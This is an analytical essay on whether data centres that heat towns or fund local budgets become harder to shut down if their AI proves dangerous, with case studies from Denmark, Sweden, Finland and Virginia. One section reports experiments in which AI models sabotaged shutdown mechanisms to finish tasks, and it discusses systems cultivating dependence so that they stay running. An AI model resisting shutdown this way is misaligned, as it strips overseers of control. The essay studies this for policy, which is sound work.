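# Does Supplying Heat, Power or Food Make an AI Site Harder to Shut Down?

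## What shutdown means and how dependence could obstruct it

An AI site is a data centre that trains or runs artificial intelligence models, together with its power and cooling plant. Some sites also provide something their neighbours need, such as waste heat for homes or greenhouses, electricity from the site's generators for the local grid, or a large share of local tax revenue. If such a site closes, its neighbours lose this bundled service, a loss that closing an ordinary data centre would not cause.

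An official might conclude one January that an AI system running at the edge of town is dangerous, when the servers that run it also heat the town. Stopping the servers that night would reduce a danger that some experts dispute, and it would leave people cold by morning. The official may decide to wait, and so may the company. No one has yet faced this full choice at an AI site, so the evidence has to come from partly similar cases, such as reactors that heated cities, towns with one large employer, and banks that governments rescued. Comparing these cases requires defining "shutdown" carefully, because it is sometimes possible to stop the dangerous system and keep the heat.

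### Model, computing and site

A model shutdown stops one AI model while the servers keep running other work. Nearly all the electricity a server draws becomes heat, whatever the server is computing, so a town that uses this heat loses nothing as long as the operator finds other work for the servers. A computing shutdown stops all the servers and ends their heat, but the site's power plant, pumps and boilers may keep working. A town that buys electricity from the site's turbines may even have more available to it. A site shutdown stops everything, including any service the site supplies.

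Shutting down only the model disrupts the neighbours little, but it may not be enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an AI system that acts through software tools: the model, its connections to those tools, the server running the program that carries out its instructions, the servers running the model itself, the processors, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. Instructions the model has already issued may still take effect after it stops, and the program may start again on another machine. An official who suspects that the system can tamper with its own controls has a reason to stop every server in the building.

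Even that may not end the danger. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on only a few, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. This weakens the official's position with the town, because residents could fairly ask why they should give up their heating if the same model is running somewhere else.

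Different parties hold authority over these levels. A company can stop its own model without anyone's permission. In August 2026, according to Perez, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest of the development. A national government can act through the company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

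The older powers that regulators and courts have over physical plant vary considerably. Perez explains that US workplace safety inspectors cannot shut a plant themselves, even when workers are in immediate danger. Only a federal court can order that, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. These powers were written for hazards such as fumes and machinery, and Perez finds no American law specific to AI that lets anyone halt a running system. A utility can also disconnect a customer, but this has little effect on a site with its own generators.

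A bundled service divides authority further. A municipal company may own the heating pipes but have no power over the servers, and whoever can stop the servers may have no duty to supply heat. A sudden shutdown can also be dangerous. Perez notes that at a process plant it can release the heat and pressure that the operators were trying to contain, which is why the law calls for a safe and orderly cessation. The same caution would apply to boilers and turbines at an AI site, so its engineers might not be able to safely obey an order to close the whole site immediately.

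### How the idea developed

The worry that people might come to need machines too much to switch them off is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published an essay, "Darwin Amongst the Machines", in a local newspaper. He suggested that machines were evolving and, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, that they would gain on people and eventually enslave them. Butler urged readers to destroy every machine. If readers replied that this was no longer possible, he argued, that would prove their servitude had begun. The essay later became part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

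*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quoted a more detailed version. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without any deliberate handover of power or seizure of it by machines. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep the whole system running would become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

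Kaczynski's argument concerns a whole society that no longer knows how to manage without its machines. A town that takes heat from servers is in a milder position, because people there still know how to run a boiler but may not have one. Money and time can solve that problem, and much of what follows depends on how much of each is needed.

After officials at the British foreign ministry asked whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut set out six properties that make any system hard to unplug. It may gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have no single point of failure, and it may be able to defend itself or to spread. The sixth property is that other valuable things may depend on it, which Sourbut labels "dependence (collateral)" and compares with firms that people describe as too big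 to fail.

Sourbut gives two reasons why dependence protects a system. Losing the service is a real harm, which makes shutting the system down a worse option. The harm also falls on particular people, who rely on the service for their livelihood, basic needs or comfort and so have a reason to resist. Either the harm or the resistance can be reduced without reducing the other. A reserve boiler removes most of the harm, but residents who do not trust it may still protest. Compensation may quiet the protest while the houses stay cold.

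The June 2026 order is a small example of the harm. CEPA, a think tank, objected that a measure meant to keep attackers from using the two models had hurt people who used them to defend computer networks, and that it came without warning or a transition period. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The government ordered the restriction even though people relied on the service and lost something without it. This is only one case, and no one lost heating, but it counts against any claim that dependence always prevents a shutdown.

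A more careful claim is that dependence makes people less willing to use shutdown powers they still formally have. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an organisation can keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to operate without the AI, and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make interruption easier. Barnett makes a related argument about governments that want to restrain AI development as a whole. As society comes to rely on AI, the most visible harms of restraint grow, even where the risks of continuing are larger. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse, and would let existing, safer models keep running to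 make restraint less disruptive. Both works reason from general principles, and neither tests the claim against past shutdowns.

### Where the dependence comes from

Much dependence can develop without anyone planning it. A data centre has heat to get rid of and a heating company wants cheap heat, so they lay a pipe between them. At first the old boilers are kept ready, so the town could do without the servers at a day's notice. Some years later the boilers need expensive repairs and have hardly run, so a sensible manager scraps them. The town depends on the site only from then on, and probably nobody involved was thinking about AI.

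A company may also cultivate dependence deliberately. Cheap heat or generous local taxes can win it a building permit and the council's goodwill, and that goodwill may help later if a regulator intervenes. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company wants good relations with its neighbours or protection, and the effect on a later shutdown may be the same. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and treats company influence and public dependence as conditions that worsen each other.

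Finally, an AI system might itself seek to become indispensable. The argument is that continuing to operate helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may favour arrangements that make it hard to close. Perez reports experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. In a separate benchmark built from realistic and harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. None of these experiments tested whether a system would try to make a town depend on it, which is a different act from interfering with a switch. A system could also benefit, without arranging anything, from a dependence that people had built up for their own reasons.

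Past cases are mainly useful for understanding dependence that grew by accident or that a company encouraged. They involve facilities such as reactors and steelworks, which cannot plan, so they provide little evidence about dependence that a machine deliberately pursued.

### What the lost service costs

A rough estimate of the harm needs four quantities:

Cost of lost service = people served × share not covered by backup × daily cost per person × days until replacement

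Backup here means existing equipment that can supply the service when the site stops. The replacement time is how long it takes to build or arrange a substitute for whatever the backup does not cover.

This example uses invented numbers and counts homes instead of people. A site heats 10,000 homes, and reserve boilers can cover 60% of them, so a shutdown leaves 4,000 without heat. If a home without heat costs its occupants $200 a day in electric heaters, hotel rooms and damage, and a new boiler plant takes 90 days, the cost to occupants is 4,000 × $200 × 90, or $72 million.

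Suppose the reserve boilers could cover every home, at an extra fuel cost of $3 a day per home. The formula above gives zero because no home goes cold, but the fuel still costs 10,000 × $3 × 90 = $2.7 million. The first case should also include fuel for the 6,000 homes on reserve boilers, but this adds only about $1.6 million and changes little. Full backup therefore cuts the cost to roughly a twenty-seventh, even though the site, the town and the danger are unchanged.

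In this example, preparation saves $800,000 for each day it takes off the replacement time. If hired mobile boilers could arrive in 10 days instead of 90, the $72 million would fall to $8 million, even with no permanent backup added.

I would not lean on such figures for more than orders of magnitude, and neither should an official. 

The multiplication counts every day without heating as equally bad, but one cold night is a nuisance, ten in a row may burst the pipes, and losing heating in July does almost no harm. The backup share can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a fallback has to be independent of the failure it is meant to cover, and reserve boilers that get their electricity or control software from the AI site would not be independent of a shutdown there. In the worst case there is no fallback. Perez imagines an AI system that diverts power from the desalination plants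 supplying most of a country's drinking water. After the system is halted, the plants need days to recover, and the population has nothing else to drink in the meantime.

The $72 million that the town would lose has to be compared with the danger of keeping the site open. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI system could cause $100 billion of damage, and that closing the site makes this one percentage point less likely. The expected benefit of closing is $1 billion, almost fourteen times the town's loss. Even a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million, which is still more than the town would lose. When the danger is that large, the cost of lost heat will seldom be a good reason to keep a site open. If dependence obstructs shutdown, it probably does so in some other way.

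### Why the political cost can differ

The political cost of a shutdown is what the people who order it could lose through protest, votes, lawsuits, lost revenue or blame. It may not match the sum above, because it depends on who bears the losses and how sure they are of them. In the example, each of the 4,000 cold households loses $18,000, while the $1 billion of avoided harm, spread over a country of 300 million people, comes to about $3 each. The households know what they are losing and who is responsible. Everyone else is slightly safer but will not notice, and if the shutdown works, nobody may ever be able to show that it was necessary.

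The danger is also likely to be in dispute when an official has to decide on a shutdown, so the official would have to justify a definite loss by citing a contested risk. Rozenshtein reports that in June 2026 the government's side said a tester had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

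People with something to lose can make use of the dispute. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services sued, and a district court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced its order with another to the same effect, and an appeals court overturned a finding that this was contempt. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 jobs lost along the Gulf Coast. Economic loss gives people a motive to sue, but the district court ruled against the department because its evidence of danger was weak, so a regulator with better evidence might have had less trouble.

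The political damage from a shutdown can also be smaller than the combined losses of the people affected. The same shutdown may be easy for a national minister, who answers to many voters who still have heating, but ruinous for a mayor, who answers mainly to those who have lost it. Governments can compensate a few thousand households. Officials can also be blamed for leaving a site open, and if that decision proves wrong, they will have to answer for far more harm than a shutdown would have caused by leaving some houses cold.

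### Three expectations and four questions

These arguments support different expectations about what happens when a dangerous site is also a useful one.

On the most pessimistic view, dependence blocks shutdown: officials keep a site running even though they accept that it is dangerous, and the service it provides becomes a reason not to look for a substitute. A milder view is that dependence only delays shutdown until a substitute exists. If so, the closing date should follow the completion of a new boiler plant or power line, and spending money on the substitute should bring that date forward. The most optimistic view is that dependence hardly matters where backup already exists, because the site closes promptly, the reserve boilers start, and any dispute is about fuel bills. The last two views are compatible, and may describe the same town before and after it buys a boiler. The pessimistic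 view would be the most worrying for AI. Even a delay of months may be tolerable only if the hazard develops slowly.

It is hard to tell whether dependence is what kept a site open. A site may stay open because the army wants its product, or because officials never believed in the danger, and the heating may then serve as a respectable excuse. The record is also biased, because a shutdown order that people fought over leaves far more documents than a shutdown that nobody proposed because the town so obviously needed the site. Known cases may therefore understate how often dependence keeps a site open.

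Four questions let us compare cases as different as a reactor and a bank. What did people depend on, and how badly would they have suffered without it? What backup existed, and how long would a replacement have taken? Who had the power to decide, and who did they answer to? Did those in charge refuse the shutdown, delay it, or carry it out?

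## What data centres supply to the places around them

Heat is the most direct service data centres provide to their neighbours, but so far the neighbours depend on it fairly little. In Odense and Stockholm, two cities known for reusing server heat, it makes up roughly a tenth or less of the heat in the local network. A scheme near Helsinki should eventually supply about 40% of its network's heat, but none of its server heat had reached a home by May 2026. Electricity and food from data centres matter even less. Tax revenue matters much more in a few places, above all Loudoun County in Virginia.

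People, not AI systems, run all the sites described here. Most are ordinary data centres, which store files, host websites and run business software, and may also run some AI. They are still useful evidence about AI sites because AI servers give off the same kind of heat.

### From the server to the radiator

Servers give off a lot of heat, but at a temperature too low for most radiators. In Odense, Denmark, heat exchangers inside Meta's data centre transfer the servers' heat to water in a closed circuit of pipes. According to the Copenhagen Centre on Energy Efficiency's *Fjernvarme Fyn utilization of surplus heat from data centers*, this heat reaches the electric heat pumps next door at about 27°C. The heat pumps, which work like large refrigerators, use it to heat other water to 70 to 75°C. Other pumps then push that water into the district heating network, which carries hot water from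 central sources to many buildings. The water heats people's homes and comes back at around 40°C.

Fjernvarme Fyn's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the annual report of Odense's heat producer, shows that a quarter of the heat its heat pumps delivered came from the electricity that ran them. The rest came from the data centre, a sewage works and the company's own plant.

Even 70°C is not always enough for district heating. Stockholm's network has an average supply temperature of 86°C, and customers' equipment has to cope with 100°C on the coldest days, according to the consultancy WSP's report *Ökad anslutning till Öppen Fjärrvärme* (2017). A network like that is unlikely to run on server heat alone, because it needs a hotter source in cold weather.

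### Odense

Facebook, now Meta, agreed in 2017 to supply heat to Fjernvarme Fyn, Odense's heating company. The first heat pumps could serve about 7,000 households. Ramboll, the engineering firm that designed the plant, put the figure after an expansion at more than 12,000 homes in *Meta*. But Odense has a large network, and surplus heat from all sources made up only 9.6% of the heat Fjernvarme Fyn produced in 2025, or about an eighth if the electricity that drives the heat pumps is included. Meta's share must be smaller, because these figures also include heat from the sewage works and several factories.

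If Meta stopped its servers, the city would have plenty of other heating equipment. Fjernvarme Fyn burns straw and wood for much of its heat and keeps a gas-fired plant, which ran on 61 days in 2025, mainly for cold spells and emergencies. The company also had 100 MW of electric boilers and was due to add another 100 MW during 2026. That addition alone is more than twice the roughly 45 MW delivered by the heat pumps beside the data centre. Some of this equipment would already be running on the coldest day of the year, so these totals don't prove that every home would stay warm, but they suggest that the main effect would be higher fuel and electricity bills.

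The city would also keep the heat pumps if the data centre shut down. Fjernvarme Fyn developed, owns and operates them, and Facebook gives the heat away, according to State of Green, a Danish body that promotes the country's environmental technology. The pumps that Fjernvarme Fyn added in 2020 can take heat from the outside air instead of the servers. Odense would lose a convenient source of free heat.

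Odense has also kept its old plant. Server heat helped the company there give up coal, but it converted the coal plant to gas as a reserve.

### Stockholm

Stockholm buys heat from many small suppliers. Its heating company, then called Fortum Värme and now Stockholm Exergi, began a scheme in 2013 that lets data centres, supermarkets and others sell waste heat to the network. The Covenant of Mayors (2023), a European association of local governments, reported that 20 suppliers provided 100 GWh a year, enough to heat 30,000 modern flats.

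The Stockholm figure covers many more homes than Odense's 12,000 but less than half the heat, because it assumes about 3.3 MWh a year for each flat, while Ramboll's figure for Odense assumes about 18 MWh for each home. The share of the network's heat is therefore a better guide to dependence than the number of homes. Stockholm Exergi's *CEO comment* gives heat sales of 7,241 GWh in 2025, so 100 GWh would be about 1.4%, and data centres supply only part of that 100 GWh. In 2018 the company's chief executive set an objective of 10% from data centres, according to Modern Power Systems' *DigiPlex data centre to heat 10 000 Stockholm households*.

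WSP explains that the heating company owns the pipes but, unlike in Odense, the supplier normally pays for, owns and runs the heat pump. If a data centre closed, its heat pump might therefore go out of use too, although the heating company owns the heat pumps in some of its contracts.

The contracts do little to secure the heat supply. Suppliers that sell at the hourly spot price don't have to deliver a set amount, so they can stop whenever running the heat pump no longer pays. WSP warned the city that it could not force a data centre to supply heat, and that deliveries would end if the operator went bankrupt or moved away. Losing a supplier is less of a concern in Stockholm because Stockholm Exergi runs around thirty production plants, according to its *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025*. The company's pricing also depends on having alternatives, since it pays suppliers what their heat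 saves it in production elsewhere. That amount is highest in cold weather and falls to zero once the outside temperature reaches 19°C.

The loose contracts make a shutdown easier in one respect, because a heating company with no right to the heat has to plan for days without it.

### Espoo and Kirkkonummi, near Helsinki

Microsoft is building data centres in Espoo and Kirkkonummi, just west of Helsinki, and the energy company Fortum has built heat pump plants beside them for about €225 million. Fortum (2026) expects server heat to cover about 40% of the 2 TWh that 250,000 heat users in the area need each year. That would be about 800 GWh, eight times what Stockholm recovers from all its suppliers.

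The plants opened before the data centres could supply them with heat. In May 2026 they were running on outside air and electric boilers, and Microsoft's heat was due to arrive in stages from 2027. The plants can therefore produce heat without the servers, but this does not show that they could replace all the heat the servers will eventually provide.

The electric boilers can produce up to 200 MW, more than the 180 MW maximum of the heat pumps that will use warm water from the servers. A hot water tank stores another 800 MWh, which could replace the heat pumps' full output for about four and a half hours, long enough to start other existing boilers but not to build new ones.

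Replacing heat pumps with electric boilers after a computing shutdown leaves the grid no worse off, provided the servers were drawing on it and not on private generators, because the shutdown also frees the electricity they were using. A boiler needs about one unit of electricity for each unit of heat, so 180 MW of heat takes about 180 MW of electricity. If Fortum's pumps perform like those in Odense, they supply the same heat using 45 MW of electricity and 135 MW of warmth from the servers, which the servers drew as electricity. Switching off both the pumps and the servers therefore frees at least 180 MW.

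The bill would move from Microsoft to Fortum, which would have to buy an extra 135 MW. At an illustrative price of €50 per MWh, that would be €162,000 a day, or about 65 cents per heat user. In a cold spell the price might be ten times higher, and the boilers might already be in use. A few weeks of that would make people angry, but it would be a very different problem from a city without heat.

The region could become more vulnerable to a shutdown as the scheme grows. Fortum expects the share of the area's heat that comes from waste heat and heat pumps to rise from almost a quarter to about 65%. It also plans to reduce the natural gas it still burns at times of peak demand. Burning less gas would not make a shutdown more harmful as long as the gas boilers stay in working order. If Fortum dismantles them, the region will have less backup heat in the coldest weather, when a shutdown would do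 the most harm.

A small town can come to depend on a single site more easily than a city can. In Ivalo, in the far north of Finland, a data centre has supplied heat to the local network since March 2026 (All Things Nordic, *Ivalo Data Centre Turns Computing Into District Heat in Finnish Sápmi*, 2026). In Mäntsälä, another Finnish town, the data centre was cut off in 2022. Developers also plan to connect sites built with AI in mind. Cooter's *Polish data center plans to send its waste heat to the neighbors* (2026) reports that the developer of a data centre in Wrocław, Poland, wants to supply heat to the city's network and says it has a particular focus on AI equipment.

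### Rules that encourage heat reuse

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is not technically or economically feasible. Each member state has to write this requirement into its own law.

Germany went further by requiring data centres that start operating from 1 July 2026 to reuse at least 10% of their energy, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The minimum rises to 15% for sites that open from July 2027 and to 20% for those that open from July 2028.

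The German government now wants to loosen the rules around these quotas. Its economics ministry published a draft in April 2026, which Orrick's *German Energy Efficiency Act* (2026) describes as a fast-track measure to finish implementing the EU directive. The cabinet approved a bill on 24 June. According to the trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026), the bill would raise the threshold for the data centre rules from 300 kW of connection power to 500 kW of installed computing capacity, exempting many smaller sites. The bill would also end operators' duty to give information to district heating companies.

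The April draft also contains a generous exemption. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, says the draft makes clear that an operator need only offer its heat to a network. The operator need not maintain the equipment to deliver it, and can set aside a vacant plot of land instead. The draft would also replace a general duty to avoid waste heat with a duty to analyse costs and benefits when planning or modernising a site. Greenpeace's *EnEfG Novelle* calls this a hollowing-out of heat reuse. The internet industry's trade association, eco (2026), also objected, but mainly to a strict limit on the energy that sites use for cooling and other overheads.

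These quotas are little help in predicting how dependent a town will become, because they measure the share of the data centre's energy that is reused, not the share of the town's heat that the data centre supplies. A 100 MW site that reuses 20% of its energy provides 20 MW, which would be a very small share of Berlin's heat but could be most of a small town's. A law meant to address shutdown would need a different measure, such as the share of winter demand that the network can meet with the site switched off.

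### Electricity for the public grid

Most data centres take far more electricity from the grid than they could give back. They have batteries and generators for emergencies, and some operators have begun to share these with the grid. Microsoft announced in 2022 that batteries at its Dublin data centre could help the Irish grid balance supply and demand. Such batteries usually run for only minutes, so they can help steady the grid but cannot power a town.

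Policy is moving towards having data centres supply more power. Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and that this equipment must take part in the electricity market. In the United States, several large technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 that included making backup generators available when power is scarce.

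There is little evidence yet that any town relies on an AI site for its electricity. For a town that did, a shutdown could cut off power if the order closed the power plant along with the servers, or if the owner could no longer pay for fuel without its computing income. An official could deal with both problems by ordering only the servers to close and agreeing beforehand who would pay to run the plant.

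### Food

Greenhouses and fish farms warmed by servers are too small to matter to anyone's food supply, and much of the activity is experimental. *Data Center heat recovery* (2023), from the Swedish research institute RISE, mentions the institute's trials of using server heat to warm an indoor vertical farm and a mealworm farm. In one of the more ambitious commercial plans, the data centre operator Green Mountain agreed in 2021 to supply warm water to a trout farm in Norway designed to produce about 9,000 tonnes a year, compared with well over a million tonnes from all of the country's fish farms.

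Food is also easier to replace than heat, since shops can buy tomatoes or trout from somewhere else within days. The grower is more exposed, because one frosty night without heat can destroy a greenhouse crop. But only one business suffers that loss, and a government could compensate the grower or prevent the damage with a spare heater.

### Tax revenue in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, near Washington, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and depends on them for revenue. In recent budgets they have provided close to two-fifths of the county's general fund, which pays for schools, police and other services. Much of this revenue comes from a tax on the computers inside the buildings. This revenue has allowed the county to lower the tax rate on people's homes.

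County officials have warned against relying on the tax revenue. Computers lose value quickly, and the tax depends on how often companies replace them, so receipts are hard to predict. In the 2021 budget year, revenue from computer equipment fell about $60 million short of the county's forecast.

Lost tax revenue is a smaller obstacle to shutting down one site than the headline share implies. Loudoun has roughly 200 data centres, so the average one provides about 0.2% of the general fund, and the county could lose any single site without much trouble. It would struggle if an order stopped a large part of the industry at once, or if most of the tax came from one enormous campus and that campus closed. Rural counties that attract a single AI developer may depend on one campus in this way.

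A shutdown would also reduce tax revenue more slowly than it would cut off heat. The county taxes equipment that a company owns, whether or not it is switched on, so revenue would shrink over the following years as the machines lost value and nobody bought new ones. A state or national government could replace the lost revenue, but a payment would not help a household with frozen pipes. But a budget shortfall affects every resident, and the elected officials who might be asked to support a shutdown would have to deal with it directly.

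### The case for sharing, and why it may not win support

Supporters of heat reuse have a good argument apart from any effect on shutdown. Data centres turn large amounts of electricity into heat, and most of them waste it while nearby homes burn fuel. In *The AI boom is giving data center waste heat a second life* (Daftari, 2026), Daniel Friedrich, a professor of energy systems at the University of Edinburgh, says that wasting the heat "makes no sense" when it could provide cheaper warmth with lower emissions. A small data centre in Manchester heats two public swimming pools and, according to its operator, saves the leisure centre about £80,000 a year. Fortum says server heat also protects customers from swings in fuel prices. *Here's how data centre heat can warm your home* (North, 2025) presents reuse as an important step towards reducing AI's effect on the climate, though not a complete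 solution.

Fairness is another argument for supplying heat. Neighbours put up with the building, the power lines and the competition for electricity, so they should get something back. It would be odd to deny them cheap heat because an official might want to shut the site down.

A town can get much of this benefit without depending on the data centre. Server heat saves fuel and cuts emissions whenever it lets a boiler stand idle, and keeping that boiler as a backup costs the town only a little in maintenance.

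The companies do not seem to have much money at stake in the heat. Friedrich estimates that selling it would cover only about 3 to 5% of a data centre's annualised costs. An operator is therefore unlikely to resist a shutdown to protect its heat sales, since it would lose far more from the idle servers. If it wants the town to depend on it, it is more likely seeking goodwill or a building permit.

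What data centres supply may not even earn them local goodwill. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and local opposition and moratorium campaigns remained strong in 2026. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and a share of the tax revenue does not always satisfy them. Loudoun, which has gained more from data centres than almost anywhere, voted in March 2025 to end their automatic right to build in the areas zoned for them.

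This counts against the idea that a company can simply buy a town's loyalty, but it is weaker evidence about how people would react to a shutdown. People who oppose a new data centre are defending what they already have. Once the data centre has heated their homes for ten years, that includes the heat, and some of them may object to losing it.

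## Two computing sites that were cut off: Mäntsälä and Stokmarknes

A data centre in Mäntsälä, southern Finland, and a bitcoin mine in Stokmarknes, northern Norway, are the closest precedents for shutting down an AI site that its neighbours rely on. The data centre supplied most of the heat in the local network when it lost its grid power in April 2022. The mine provided about a fifth of the local grid company's income until the municipality let its permit lapse in September 2024. Local dependence did not prevent either site from being cut off. But neither was cut off because its computers were dangerous, and the neighbours mainly faced higher bills.

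### Mäntsälä before the cut

Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine, opened a data centre in Mäntsälä in 2014. The town's electricity company, now called Nivos, paid for a plant to recover heat from the servers, and the plant started up in December 2015. The town expected to halve its gas use and cut heating costs by 5%, according to *Finnish city using Yandex data centres to heat its hot water* (Alsop, 2016).

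By 2022 the servers provided about 70% of the energy for the local district heating, according to the trade magazine DCD. Yandex claimed that its heat reached 75% of the area's homes. The Register's *Off the grid, Day 10* (2022) puts the heat supplied at about 20 GWh a year. *Yandex Data Center in Finland Is Left Without Power* (Smolaks, 2022) reports that the site heated nearly 1,000 homes, and cites the Russian newspaper RBC, which called Yandex the municipality's largest taxpayer.

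The town used only a small part of the heat the site could produce. It used 20 GWh a year, an average of 2.3 MW, and most reports give the site's capacity as 40 MW. Its later owner's plan to triple capacity to 75 MW implies a figure nearer 25 MW, but even then a tenth of the servers could have met the town's average use.

### Who ended the supply

Yandex bought its electricity from Nivos Energia, the part of the Nivos group that sells power, until that contract ran out at the start of 2021. It then moved to a five-year deal with Ilmatar, a Finnish wind energy company. Another Nivos company, Nivos Verkot, owned the wires and delivered the electricity.

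Ilmatar then ended the deal early. Yandex told DCD that Ilmatar did so unilaterally and on formal grounds, although Yandex had tried to negotiate and offered better rates. Ilmatar's chief executive confirmed the termination to The Register but would not give a reason. Nivos Verkot disconnected the site on 25 April 2022. Marko Ahl, who ran Nivos, said Finland's Electricity Market Act required the network company to do this because Yandex no longer had a contract with an electricity seller. He promised to restore the connection if Yandex found a new seller.

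That explanation is only partly satisfying. A network company may have to disconnect a customer without a supplier, but Ahl's group also included a supplier, which did not take Yandex on. DCD pointed out that European universal service rules protect households and some small businesses, so no electricity seller had to accept a customer as large as Yandex. Sellers were still free to do so, because the European Union had sanctioned Yandex's deputy chief executive in March but not the company.

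The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation for why nobody would sell to Yandex, and DCD described the cut as clearly related to the war but said the exact reason was unknown. But DCD also says Ilmatar ended the deal at the start of 2022, which, taken literally, was before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February. Ilmatar may therefore have had a commercial reason to end the deal, and the war may then have kept other sellers away.

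No government ordered the disconnection. According to Russian Search News, the chairman of the Finnish parliament's foreign affairs committee found Yandex's presence problematic but said Finland could not immediately block the company.

### Diesel for the servers, gas for the homes

The data centre kept running on its own diesel generators, at about a fifth of its normal capacity according to Finnish press reports. DCD's *Yandex data center in Finland loses power* cites RBC's estimate that full operation would burn 12,000 litres of diesel an hour and cost more than €600,000 a day. At a fifth of that load, the fuel would cost about €125,000 a day. A Russian data centre executive expected Yandex to reduce the load further, perhaps to 1 MW, and shift work to its sites in Russia. DCD understood that Yandex had already moved some of the work.

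This would discourage an official hoping to stop a dangerous AI system. Cutting the grid connection made the computing expensive and pushed some of it abroad, but the owner still controlled what kept running. The town lost the site's heat almost at once, and DCD reported that the site seemed to be supplying little or none.

It is not obvious why so much of the heat disappeared. A fifth of 40 MW is 8 MW, well above the 2.3 MW that the town used on average. The site's normal load may have been much lower than its capacity, and Yandex said only that the heat recovery system would return to full operation once the site was back on grid power. Still, judging by these figures, the operator of a site like this one could stop the dangerous work, shut down nine-tenths of the servers, and run harmless computing on the rest to keep the heat flowing.

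Nivos made up the shortfall with natural gas and light fuel oil. In March it had assured customers that the heat would continue, and it seems to have kept that promise, since the press reported a change of fuel but didn't mention cold homes. Nivos had never promised that the heat would come from Yandex. Ahl's March statement, as DCD quotes it, named gas and oil as the likely replacements, and the company said it had backup fuels ready.

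Nivos had also been preparing a longer-term substitute since 2021, as tensions with Russia grew, and sped up its plans after the invasion. In April 2022 it announced that it was buying a plant that burns wood pellets or grain. It expected the plant to provide a third of the network's energy. The plant was due at the end of the year, about eight months after the cut. It could meet summer demand alone but would need other heat sources to help in winter.

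The main backup, gas, was vulnerable because much of it came from Russia. On 21 May, less than four weeks after the disconnection, Russia stopped exporting gas to Finland, which turned to supplies arriving through Estonia. Nivos also had oil, so the stoppage need not have left anyone without heat. But replacing a Russian company's heat with Russian gas does not make a town independent of Russia, and a dispute with one supplier can easily become a dispute with both.

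### What it cost households

Nobody seems to have published how much the change of fuel added to Mäntsälä's heating bills. At an illustrative €100 per MWh, replacing 20 GWh of free heat for a full year would cost €2 million. If homes used all of it, that would be €2,000 each for 1,000 homes, or €800 each for the 2,500 homes in more recent accounts. A cut that lasted only through the warm months would cost far less.

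The data centre's savings in normal times suggest a smaller figure. Alsop reported an expected saving of 5% on heating costs, and Nebius, which now owns the site, says the site's heat cut connected households' costs by around 10% in 2025. Losing a 10% saving raises a bill by about 11%. The increase would probably have been larger in 2022 because fuel prices were so high.

Even a full set of Mäntsälä bills would be hard to interpret, because heating prices rose in places that had lost no data centre. In Helsinki the energy part of the heating price rose by nearly 30% in autumn 2021 and again in winter 2022, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumer Ombudsman examines higher district heating prices by Helen*. Helen, the city's heating company, announced further changes in August 2022 and blamed the war for its rising costs in *Significant increase in costs impacts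 the price of district heat* (2022). The authority thought the total price of district heating should rise by no more than 15% a year. A heating company held to that limit would have to absorb part of a sudden cost increase or spread it over several years.

### Back to server heat

It is unclear when grid power returned. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian businesses, kept the Finnish site and renamed itself Nebius. It now rents out computing power for AI, so Mäntsälä is now fully an AI site. By late 2024 the servers were heating homes again, and Nebius was planning to triple the site's capacity to 75 MW.

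The larger site may not make the town more dependent on it. Jameson (2025), in *Caverion signs $91m technical solutions deal for Mäntsälä data centre expansion*, puts the recovered heat at 20 GWh a year, the same as under Yandex. A second operator, Verne, is building a data centre in the town and also plans to supply waste heat, according to Castrén & Snellman's *Verne Global data center project in Mäntsälä*. With two suppliers, the town could lose one and still get some server heat, unless a shutdown order covered every AI site in the country.

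Mäntsälä therefore went back to relying on a site that had stopped supplying it with heat. That is reasonable if the heat is cheap and the boilers remain. The pellet plant would leave the town better prepared for another cutoff than it was for the first.

### Why Mäntsälä is weak evidence

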